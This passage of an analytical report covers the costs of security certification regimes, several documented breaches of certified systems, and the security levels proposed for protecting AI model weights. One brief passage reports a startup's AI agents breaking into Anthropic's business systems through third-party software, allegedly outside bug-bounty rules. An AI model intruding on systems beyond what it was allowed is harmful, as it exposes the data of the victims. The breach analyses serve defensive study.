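The owner of a graded system pays an assessor, builds the defences required at the system's level, waits for approval, and spends staff time on paperwork instead of security. Public records contain the most information about assessors' fees, which are usually the smallest of these burdens.

### What assessors charge

Chinese public bodies publish the highest price they will pay for an MLPS assessment. In June 2025 Haikou's Jiangdong New Area administration (海口江东新区管理局) invited bids to assess and penetration-test a Level 3 system for a connected-car trial. It capped the assessment at 80,000 yuan (about $11,000) and the penetration testing at 63,900 yuan. The testing had to be done every quarter for a year, so the cap allowed an average of about 16,000 yuan ($2,200) per test. By comparison, an OC3 crime syndicate on RAND's scale has up to $1 million for one operation.

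Large buyers seem to get lower prices. In October 2025 Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, offered up to 7.2 million yuan for the assessment of 131 systems, or about 55,000 yuan each (上海市徐汇区政府采购中心, *2025年徐汇区网络安全等保测评（第二次）政府采购*, 2025). The district did not price its 110 Level 3 and 21 Level 2 systems separately, but even if the Level 2 assessments were free, the Level 3 ones would average at most about 65,000 yuan, nearly a fifth below the Haikou cap. These figures are ceilings, and the winning bids may have been lower.

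Both buyers wanted the assessor to help repair the faults it found and then test again, so these prices don't show the cost of repairs separately. No official figure seems to exist for what owners spend on repairs at Level 2 or Level 3. Equipment for a central logging system or a second site would cost extra, and most of the people who quote prices for it also sell it.

American figures are more complete, because the Defense Department had to estimate the cost of CMMC before it issued its 2024 rule:

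| Item | Small firm | Larger firm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessed | $6,000 | $4,000 | One year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | $37,000 | $49,000 | Three years |
| Level 2, certified by an outside assessor | $105,000 | $118,000 | Three years |
| Level 3 assessment, on top of Level 2 | Just over $10,000 | Just over $40,000 | Three years |
| Level 3 engineering, initial | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | Once |
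| Level 3 engineering, continuing | $490,000 | $4.1 million | One year |

A small firm pays $105,000 for Level 2 certification, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessor. The rest, more than twice that amount, pays for the firm's own managers and outside consultants to prepare for the assessment, take part in it and report the results.

The Level 2 estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 security requirements because the department reasoned that contractors had owed that work since 2017. Low scores in the 2022 survey of contractors suggest that many had not done it, and those contractors still have to pay for the engineering. The department needed a modest estimate to defend its rule, and the security firms that publish higher estimates sell compliance services.

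The department included engineering costs at Level 3 because the requirements were new. Over three years, a larger firm would spend about $33 million on defences and about $160,000 on the two assessments, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. The department estimated that the whole programme would cost industry about $4 billion a year.

### Waiting and paperwork

In a January 2024 Government Accountability Office report on FedRAMP, agencies and cloud providers put the cost of an authorisation anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The range is wide partly because records were poor, as the White House budget office had not told agencies how to track these costs. Participants also complained of slow replies during the process and of providers that had started before they were ready.

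A provider that expects $2 million a year in federal sales loses that much if approval takes a year, which could easily exceed the assessor's fee. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced that the wait for approval had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. That is a large improvement if it lasts, but the agency was reporting on its own reform, and the figure excludes the time a provider spends preparing.

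CMMC could also produce queues for assessment. The department assumed that certifying a small firm takes an assessor's team 120 hours. If 77,000 organisations each need a certificate every three years, that is about three million hours a year, enough to occupy about 1,700 assessors full time.

The best-known evidence on paperwork comes from the State Department. Its chief information security officer, John Streufert, told a House subcommittee in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of security documents for about 150 major systems, or $1,400 a page. Meanwhile, his office had begun scanning computers every few days and grading each site on the faults found. By the office's own scoring, risk on the main unclassified network fell by about 90 per cent in a year.

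Streufert was promoting the replacement, and the scores covered only faults that a scanner can detect. But the money was spent, and it could very likely have bought more security. Some of the spending would have been necessary anyway, because a defender needs an accurate list of machines and a plan for responding to a break-in.

The Haikou contract is a small Chinese example. It required the assessor to write up the owner's security rules as well as test the system. MLPS assessors also examine those rules, so the owner can buy the documents from the company that will assess them, and the owner's staff may never read them.

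| Cost | Best available figure | Who supplied it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Up to 80,000 yuan for one MLPS Level 3 assessment; about $31,000 for one CMMC Level 2 assessment | Public buyers in China; the Defense Department | The Chinese figure is a ceiling, the American one a forecast |
| Engineering | $21.1 million at the start and $4.1 million a year for a larger firm at CMMC Level 3 | Defense Department | The department made it before anybody had gone through a Level 3 assessment |
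| Delay | More than a year for FedRAMP, before the reform | The agency that runs it | Leaves out preparation |
| Paperwork | $133 million for about 150 systems over six years | A State Department official | No measure of the security that the money could have bought |

### Why small organisations pay more

The price of an assessment depends mostly on the system and very little on the size of its owner. The Pentagon estimates that Level 2 certification would cost a contractor with $5 million in yearly revenue about 0.7 per cent of that revenue, and one with $500 million less than 0.01 per cent. At Level 1, the smaller firm would pay more in dollars as well as in share of revenue, because the Pentagon assumed it would have to hire outside help.

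Xuhui's list of systems includes the core records systems of 13 neighbourhood health centres, all at Level 3 and so due for a test every year. Having to find and pay its own assessor would burden a health centre far more than a large hospital. The district avoids this by buying the assessments for all the centres in one contract.

RAND's benchmark has a similar effect on AI developers. An SL3 security team needs at least 24 people, so a start-up with 60 employees would need two security specialists for every three other staff. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven American compliance regimes, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warned that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms. They expected binding government standards to give the best protection and put the heaviest burden on industry. Pooled buying could help here too. A small developer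 could rent space in an already assessed secure facility built by someone else, if one existed.

### The price of SL3, SL4 and SL5

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate for SL3 or SL4, but RAND's staffing rules allow a rough one. Under its 5 per cent rule for SL3, a developer with 4,000 employees would need a security team of 200. That is twice the figure RAND gives for SL4, so team size probably doesn't separate the two levels at a large company. At $500,000 a year per specialist, the team would cost $100 million a year.

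RAND's SL3 includes the measures in CMMC Level 3. The Pentagon estimated that these would cost a larger firm $21.1 million initially, plus $4.1 million a year. That estimate was for defence contractors, and adapting a training cluster might cost several times more.

These sums are small beside what developers spend on computing. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, and that November Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan. A $100 million security team would cost 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's planned investment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company has since raised $81 billion by selling shares. A frontier developer that stayed below SL3 could not easily attribute this to a lack of money.

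SL5 is much more expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". At $30 billion, that would equal 60 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 plan, or 6 per cent of OpenAI's. But this covers whole facilities, and a developer would need data centres anyway. The extra cost of securing them could be far lower, and Nevo does not estimate it separately.

Staffing an SL5 site is also expensive. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the secure rooms at all times. A room open around the clock therefore needs 336 staff hours a week, or nine or ten full-time staff, allowing for holidays. Where protected material is kept outside locked containers, guards must answer an alarm within five minutes, which in practice means keeping them on site.

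Money also cannot buy everything quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

### The dispute over research speed

The experts RAND consulted argued most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow work, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture. They disagreed about how much these measures would help and how much they would cost.

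RAND suggested that safer ways of using the weights would considerably ease the conflict over whether to limit access to a few dozen people, since a researcher who needs only the model's answers does not need the files.

How practical it is to limit direct access to a few people depends on how often researchers need the weights themselves. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and gives direct access to 30 people, who run jobs for everyone else. If each researcher needs two hours of direct work a week, the requests take 1,000 hours of the 1,200 that those 30 people work, leaving them little time for their own research. If each researcher needs half a day a week, the company would need at least 50 people with access.

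Both sides of the dispute over output limits can be right about the burden, because they may have different work in mind. A connection of one megabit a second can carry the text of hundreds of AI agents. But researchers who study how a model works often want its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while handling each token. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, stored at 16 bits each, the activations for one token take up 16 megabits, which the same connection would need 16 seconds to send.

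Researchers could analyse the activations inside the enclave and send out only the results, but the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding there would slow them down. Finding a bug in 15 attempts might take an afternoon today. It would take about two weeks if each attempt needed a day's review, as RAND's SL4 requires for changes to code that touches the weights. Much of this delay would fall on safety researchers, since studying a model's internals is one of the main ways to check whether it is deceiving its users.

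The proposal limits the slowdown by letting models and researchers test code elsewhere on the secure network. That might preserve most of the speed at a company whose models do most of the research, but it would help less where people work directly with the weights.

Checking answers for hidden data avoids most of the harm that a tight output limit would do to public services. Rinberg and colleagues designed their scheme mainly to take a developer from SL3 to SL4, by lengthening a secret theft of the weights from minutes or hours to days or years. The developer uses more computing power instead of losing customers. If checking an answer takes a fifth of the computing needed to write it, and the developer checks one answer in ten, total computing rises by 2 per cent.

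Developers' claims about how much security slows them down deserve some caution. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind cites "substantial costs to innovation" as a reason against stricter security for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, but accepts them for models that could replace its AI research teams. It gives no figure in either case, and it has an interest in overstating the slowdown because its own work would be affected. People who promote SL5 have the opposite interest. Anthropic measured lost productivity in its mock-up of a highly secure research environment, and publishing those measurements would do more to settle the dispute than further expert opinion.

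### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

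No law required the delay, and part of it was for alignment, so security does not account for all of it. It does show roughly how long a delay a company thinks it can accept. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

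Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had thought the delay ruinous.

The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the decision but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

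On these estimates, a 42-day delay at one company slows AI progress worldwide by only two or three days. About 94 per cent of the delay is lost because rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. Acting alone is therefore an inefficient way for a company to slow AI.

The case is stronger if the purpose is security, because the extra protection for Anthropic's weights works whether or not OpenAI or Google also waits. However, a thief can still try another developer.

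### Paying alone or preparing early

Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if each decides for itself, because a company that spends heavily while its rivals do not will fall behind, and because each company suffers only part of the harm that a theft would cause.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and that a security programme costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. The programme would save the developer an expected $500 million a year, so the developer would refuse to pay for it, even though it would save society as a whole an expected $5.5 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever most of the damage falls on outsiders.

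In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made the same complaint about competition, writing that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The signers may also find it convenient to blame competition for choices their employers could make differently. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can hold back for a few weeks on its own. The argument about competition is much stronger for SL5, which would restrict daily work for as long as it was in place.

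A company can reduce the disruption to research by preparing for restrictions well before it imposes them. It can design walls, order shielded racks, ask chipmakers for security features and build up a vetting team while its researchers work as before. It would isolate the network and ban interactive coding only when a model needed those protections. Nevo argues that this preparation does not in itself slow AI progress. RAND advises developers who must move up several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones.

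The case for preparing early is convincing for hardware and buildings, where a company can't make up for a late start. But preparation costs money that a rival could spend on computing, and the company might never use the secure rooms it paid for.

Early preparation also doesn't remove the burden of switching on SL5. The SL5 draft allows six months for the switch, about four times as long as Anthropic's delay and longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies. A developer would have to decide well before it knew whether its next model needed SL5, and work more slowly while its rivals did not. It can prepare alone, but switching would be much easier if competitors had to do so at the same time.

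Governments could also pay for some of the preparation. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department fund small prototype sites, which would run finished models but not train new ones. Such a site could take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous. The government would then build and own the full-scale facilities and run them with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Several developers could share the expensive parts, although a thief could then target several companies' weights at one site.

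## Breaches of graded systems

Six breaches between 2014 and 2025 are documented publicly in enough detail to compare how the attackers got in and which safeguards failed. Two exposed American federal data, one hit a Chinese police force, and three hit large South Korean companies. Investigators seldom publish a breached system's protection level, but they more often publish whether its approval was valid and what the approval covered.

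South Korea requires internet providers, data centres and large online businesses to hold a state security certificate called ISMS. A fuller version, ISMS-P, also covers personal data. Both last three years, with annual follow-up checks. The certificates had no levels when these breaches happened, but in March 2026 legislators allowed stricter requirements for some companies, as security professor 강은성 (2026) explains in *침해사고와 보안 인증*.

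### Systems that nobody had approved

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records, and in 2014 it also ran most of the government's background checks. That May, intruders logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor that did some of the checks. They eventually took the background files of 21.5 million people, and SecurityWeek reports that they also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The files covered debts, drug use and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to recruit or blackmail. Officials suspected hackers based in China.

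FISMA requires every federal system to have a valid authorisation. Esser (2015), OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, told Congress that the agency had to renew the authorisations of 21 systems in the 2014 fiscal year and missed the deadline for 11 of them. Nearly a quarter of OPM's 47 major systems were therefore running without approval. The same problem had appeared in 2010 and improved enough by 2012 for the auditors to drop it, but it later returned.

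According to The Washington Times (2015), the auditors recommended shutting down the unauthorised systems, which included some used for background checks, but OPM's director kept them running. *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2015), quotes the next audit, which came after OPM disclosed the theft. By then, up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation, and OPM still had no complete list of its servers, databases and network devices.

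A stolen password worked because OPM had not required its staff and contractors to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, although federal policy had called for this for years. The expired authorisations do not explain the theft by themselves. A proper reassessment would have recorded the fault, but the agency had not fixed serious weaknesses that its inspector general had been reporting since at least 2005. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

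Two South Korean phone companies had certificates that did not cover the networks the attackers entered. Hackers got into SK Telecom's internal network in August 2021 and added malicious software to its customer authentication system in June 2022. In April 2025 they copied phone numbers, subscriber numbers and other records of 23.2 million users, as the Asia Business Daily reported. SK Telecom had not encrypted the stored secret keys that its customers' SIM cards use to prove their identity to the network. A thief who has a card's key may be able to make a working copy of the card. When the privacy regulator announced its findings, it told the company to get ISMS-P certification for the affected networks, according to MLex (2025).

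At KT, another phone company, the attackers used femtocells, which are small base stations that improve reception in homes and shops. They copied the login credentials from femtocells that KT had lost and put them into their own devices. KT's network accepted the devices for nearly a year, until September 2025. The attackers made customers' phones connect through these devices, intercepted payment codes and charged purchases to 368 people.

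South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2026), found that KT had made the femtocells' credentials valid for ten years and not restricted the internet addresses they could connect from, so even foreign addresses worked. KT's ISMS-P certificate covered some of its computer services but not the phone network, so assessors had no reason to check the femtocells for certification. They might have missed the ten-year credentials even if they had.

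If a frontier developer's SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate covered only the service that customers use, its weights would be outside the scope of the assessment, as KT's phone network was.

### A police database without a password

In mid-2022 a seller calling themselves ChinaDan offered to sell what they said were records on a billion people, taken from a Shanghai police server. Chinese authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak, according to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022). Journalists phoned people named in a sample of the records, and everyone who answered confirmed the details. This is good evidence that the data were genuine, but it doesn't confirm the figure of a billion.

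The attacker may not have needed any skill. According to Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach*, the police kept the database on Alibaba's cloud, and somebody had apparently left a dashboard for managing it open to the internet without a password for more than a year. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, dates the exposure to April 2021 or earlier. Hmaidi and Arcesati's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* describes how the hackers wiped the original database and left a ransom note before they put the data up for sale.

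There seems to be no public record of the database's MLPS level, its last assessment or any official finding. Level 3 is the likely level for a city-wide police database. If the Shanghai police had graded it at that level, an assessor should have visited at least once while the dashboard was open. A missing password would fail the login checks even at Level 1.

The police may never have had the system assessed, or the assessor may not have known about the dashboard. An assessor could plausibly have missed it because a cloud customer and its provider may each assume that the other is responsible for a management tool. Chinese authorities questioned Alibaba executives about outdated systems, according to ASIS International, but a missing password on a customer's dashboard is not obviously the cloud company's fault. Even if Alibaba was partly responsible, the police had failed to apply a control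 that the scheme required.

### A certified retailer and a former employee

Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, had a valid ISMS-P certificate that covered the service its attacker entered. It first obtained the certification for all its services in March 2021 and renewed it in March 2024, according to 안 (2026), in *[단독] 초유의 제재 나오나⋯쿠팡 ISMS-P 인증취소 절차 돌입*. In November 2025 it disclosed a leak that the regulator later estimated had affected about 37.5 million people.

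When a customer logs in to a site like Coupang, the server issues an electronic pass and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make passes that the site accepts, without knowing a customer's password. Coupang's key management system let staff see these signing keys in plain text even when their work did not require it. Coupang did not replace one of the keys after an employee who had seen it left the company in December 2024. The former employee used it to collect names, email addresses, phone numbers and delivery addresses.

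Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* reports that the regulator blamed the leak on negligence rather than sophisticated hacking. Coupang's system for detecting unusual traffic used the same alarm threshold for pages with personal data as for ordinary product pages, according to Hwang, a reporter at DigitalToday. As a result, a surge that would have been suspicious on an address page looked normal. Coupang noticed the theft only after the attacker sent threatening emails and customers complained.

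A government team also checked Coupang against the ISMS-P criteria. The team's February 2026 findings appear in Biometric Update's *South Korea publishes investigation results into coupang data breach*. Coupang had not separated its development systems from those that serve customers. Its own rules required signing keys to stay in the key management system, but a developer who still worked there had one on a laptop.

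These faults may have developed after the 2024 renewal, or the assessors may have missed them. A follow-up check was due around March 2025, three months after the employee had left with a working key. In October 2026 a senior official told parliament that an ordinary certification review was a one-week examination of documents, and that a new, stricter version lasts at least two weeks and includes site visits. Coupang's documents contained a sensible rule about signing keys, and an assessor would have had to look at the developer's laptop to learn that it had failed.

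In RAND's terms, the former employee resembles an OC3 insider. This case shows that when a frontier developer removes the account of somebody who could have copied a key, it also has to replace every key that person could see, including any that decrypt the weights.

### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft sells cloud services to federal agencies under FedRAMP authorisations. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts in Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most complete account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts.

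The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but its staff replaced these keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them after a replacement caused a major outage that year. Microsoft had no alarm for old keys that were still active. A separate software flaw let authentication tokens signed with a consumer key open the accounts of companies and government departments. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers into almost any mailbox on the service.

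State Department analysts, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert they had written themselves. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences, which the department happened to have. The victims in Britain did not have this log, which made it harder for investigators there to check what had happened.

Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that they had probably found it in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon learned that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred".

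It also found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing passes. NIST SP 800-53 has a control for key management, but it leaves each organisation to decide how it will create, store and destroy its keys. A provider can therefore satisfy the control by writing down a weak procedure and following it. Microsoft's flaw would also have been hard to find by checking controls one at a time, because it arose from how two login systems worked together.

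An attack outside the baseline may still be preventable. Google records most of the passes it issues and can reject any it did not issue, and Amazon's signing keys work only for narrow purposes. The board interviewed all the major American cloud companies and found that each practice it recommended was already in use at one or more of them. Any one of these practices would have helped prevent, limit or detect the attack. The government's rules had fallen behind the practices of the better companies, and the board asked NIST to update its catalogue and FedRAMP to review important providers again after serious incidents.

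The board also recommended that providers keep records of access to a signing key for at least two years after the key expires. Weights need a similar rule because a stolen model may be useful for years. A developer that deletes its logs after a month could discover a theft without learning how it happened.

### Sorting the causes

Most of the breaches had several causes:

| Breach | Approval at the time | Required control that was missing | Control that failed | Gap in the baseline |
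|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Lapsed for 11 of 47 major systems | Second proof of identity at login | None identified | None identified |
| Shanghai police, 2022 | Unknown | Password on the dashboard | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft, 2023 | FedRAMP authorisation | None identified | Check on which accounts a key could open | Replacing and tracking signing keys |
| SK Telecom, 2021–25 | Affected network not certified | Encryption of SIM keys | Detection, for more than three years | None identified |
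| KT, 2024–25 | Phone network outside the certificate | Limits on which devices could connect | Detection of unusual connections | None identified |
| Coupang, 2025 | Valid ISMS-P certificate | Separate development systems | Traffic alarm and key storage rule | None identified |

Each cause calls for a different response. A regulator can deal with lapsed or partial approvals by listing every system that matters and not letting owners leave any out. Better assessors would catch missing passwords. Finding controls that exist on paper but fail in use takes a tester who tries to get past them, and closing a gap in the baseline means rewriting it after each serious breach elsewhere.

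The table cannot show how common each cause is. Simple failures are probably overrepresented among breaches with a full public account, because a missing password is easy to explain and a very skilled attacker may leave investigators no evidence. The Microsoft breach nearly went unexplained. Only one of the six breaches clearly involved a gap in the baseline, but such gaps may matter much more for a frontier developer, because a foreign intelligence service can study the baseline and look for what it leaves out.

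### More breaches can mean better protection

South Korean legislators have treated breaches as proof that security certificates do not work. Companies with ISMS or ISMS-P certificates reported 531 security incidents from 2021 to the middle of 2026, according to 방 (2026), *이연희 의원 "ISMS 인증 무용...대기업 과징금 경감 수단 전락"*. The yearly number rose from 21 in 2021 to 101 in 2023 and 178 in 2025, with another 110 in the first half of 2026. At a parliamentary hearing that October, the legislator Lee Yeon-hee asked what certification was for if certified companies still got hacked, and complained that no company had ever lost its certificate over a breach. A hearing on withdrawing Coupang's certificate is due on 9 December.

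강은성 thinks this criticism goes too far. ISMS-P certifies that a company has a working system for managing security, and its criteria include a plan for responding to break-ins, which implies that some will happen. Attackers can study a company for years, and new flaws appear after the assessment. He also notes that some of the breached companies held ISO 27001 certificates, yet hardly anybody blamed that standard.

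One breach does not discredit a certificate, but if no number of breaches could count against it, the government would have no reason to make companies pay for it. The certificate has to make breaches rarer or less harmful than they would be without it. The 531 incidents cannot show whether it does, because nobody knows how many the same companies would have had if they were uncertified.

A comparison with uncertified companies would help, but a raw count would mislead. South Korea's law applies to the largest online businesses, which hold the most data and attract the most attackers. The following numbers are invented:

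| | Certified, large | Uncertified, small |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Serious attacks on each per year | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 4% |
| Breaches per year | 50 | 20 |
| Share of breaches reported | 80% | 30% |
| Breaches reported | 40 | 6 |

In this example, the certified companies report nearly seven times as many breaches as the small companies, although each attack on them is only a quarter as likely to succeed. With the small companies' defences, they would have 200 breaches a year instead of 50. Certification therefore prevents 150 breaches a year, even though newspaper coverage makes it look like a failure.

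But the same 50 breaches could occur even if the certificate were useless. If attackers made an average of only 12.5 attempts on each large company, and each attempt had the same 4 per cent chance of success as at a small one, the total would again be 50. Researchers would need to count failed attacks to tell the two cases apart, but companies rarely report them, and many would not recognise a serious attempt that failed early.

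### Breaches that nobody reports

Successful attacks can also stay hidden. KT learned in March 2024 that malicious software had infected its servers, but it did not tell the authorities. The PIPC eventually identified 38 infected servers that handled personal data. When investigators began checking phone companies in April 2025, after the SK Telecom breach, KT deleted logs from ten of the infected servers. The PIPC could not determine what the intruders had done on those ten, so the number of people affected is unknown. It accused KT of obstructing the investigation. It also referred LG U+, a third phone company, to investigators for destroying evidence about a separate leak.

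Other companies do not notice the breach. SK Telecom's intruders were in its network for three years and eight months before the company saw a large amount of data leaving. Customers gave Microsoft, Coupang and KT their first warning, and in Shanghai the thief left a ransom note. Data thieves often reveal themselves because they want to sell what they took, demand a ransom or spend other people's money. A state that copied a frontier model to run on its own computers would have no reason to announce it, so counts of known breaches are a poor guide to the thefts that matter most for model weights.

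The size of a known breach can be hard to measure. One South Korean government team counted about 33.7 million accesses to a page of members' details at Coupang. The privacy regulator removed repeat visits and people whose records no longer existed from that count, then added at least 4.3 million non-members whose details appeared in customers' address lists. Independent investigations like these are uncommon. The US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, less than a year after the board's Microsoft report.

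### Comparing similar organisations

A fairer test compares certified organisations with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson published such a study of American hospitals in 2018. Hospitals could receive federal money if they attested that they used electronic health records properly, which included reviewing their security risks. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group.

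The hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders. The hospitals made the declaration themselves, without the outside assessor that MLPS or ISMS-P requires, so a stricter scheme might do better. Still, the result suggests that certification can help against ordinary attackers but do little about dishonest employees, who are one of the main threats to model weights.

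The British government reports a much larger effect for Cyber Essentials, its certificate for five basic controls such as software updates and access limits. It says organisations with those controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Claims are a useful measure because companies have a financial reason to report their losses. But careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, and the government promotes the scheme, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference. Claims are also a poor measure of espionage, because the victim may never notice a loss.

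Neither method would work well for frontier AI, because so few companies hold frontier weights. If five developers each had a 5 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of no thefts in two years would be about 60 per cent. If strict security cut each developer's annual risk to 1 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Two years without a theft would therefore be only one and a half times as likely under strict security as under weak security. It would take nearly 15 years without a theft for the evidence to favour strict security by 20 to 1, even if every theft were detected.

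## Incidents at AI developers

In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights, which developers keep to themselves, as of December 2025. A year later, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's closed weights. The finding no longer quite holds for closed weights in general, because in November 2026 a company that hosts other firms' models said that intruders had reached some customers' unfinished models. Outsiders and employees have also taken code, documents and internal messages from several AI developers.

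### Weights that got out

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that turned out to belong to the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy leaked.

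These leaks are consistent with the statement by Bengio and colleagues only if theft excludes leaks by people authorized to hold the files. The leaks did little damage, since Meta published LLaMA's successor openly that July and Mistral's model was already out of date. But if a developer gave a dangerous model to hundreds of approved outsiders, a single careless recipient could leak it.

In the 2026 case, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. Later that month, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second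 Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights. Many were probably customers' versions of open models, which would make them much less valuable than a frontier developer's weights.

The intruders seem to have wanted access tokens to resell instead, according to 杨. In this trade, known as LLMjacking, thieves sell the use of a hosted model and the victim gets the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a day. The trade may help explain why criminals have not been caught with frontier weights, because someone with a stolen login can sell a model's answers immediately, while a thief with the weights must first find the chips to run them.

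States have more use for the weights and more patience than other attackers. The security reviews that Mehta describes reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, so a state could have copied their models without anybody noticing. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

### Secrets other than weights

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times report by Cade Metz. OpenAI had not told the FBI either, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, though outsiders have had no way to check this.

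Employees can take more, with less effort. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about six megabytes, which a connection capped at one megabit a second would transfer in under a minute. Stealing model weights over the same connection would take months.

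A few older convictions for stealing trade secrets come from neighbouring fields. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to one count in 2020 and received a presidential pardon in January 2021.

In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' account is unproven.

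The same month, Cathedral, a small security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

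Source code has leaked too. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from Mistral, including training data, and threatened to publish them if nobody paid. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software kit and said its core systems were unaffected, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

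### Copying a model through its answers

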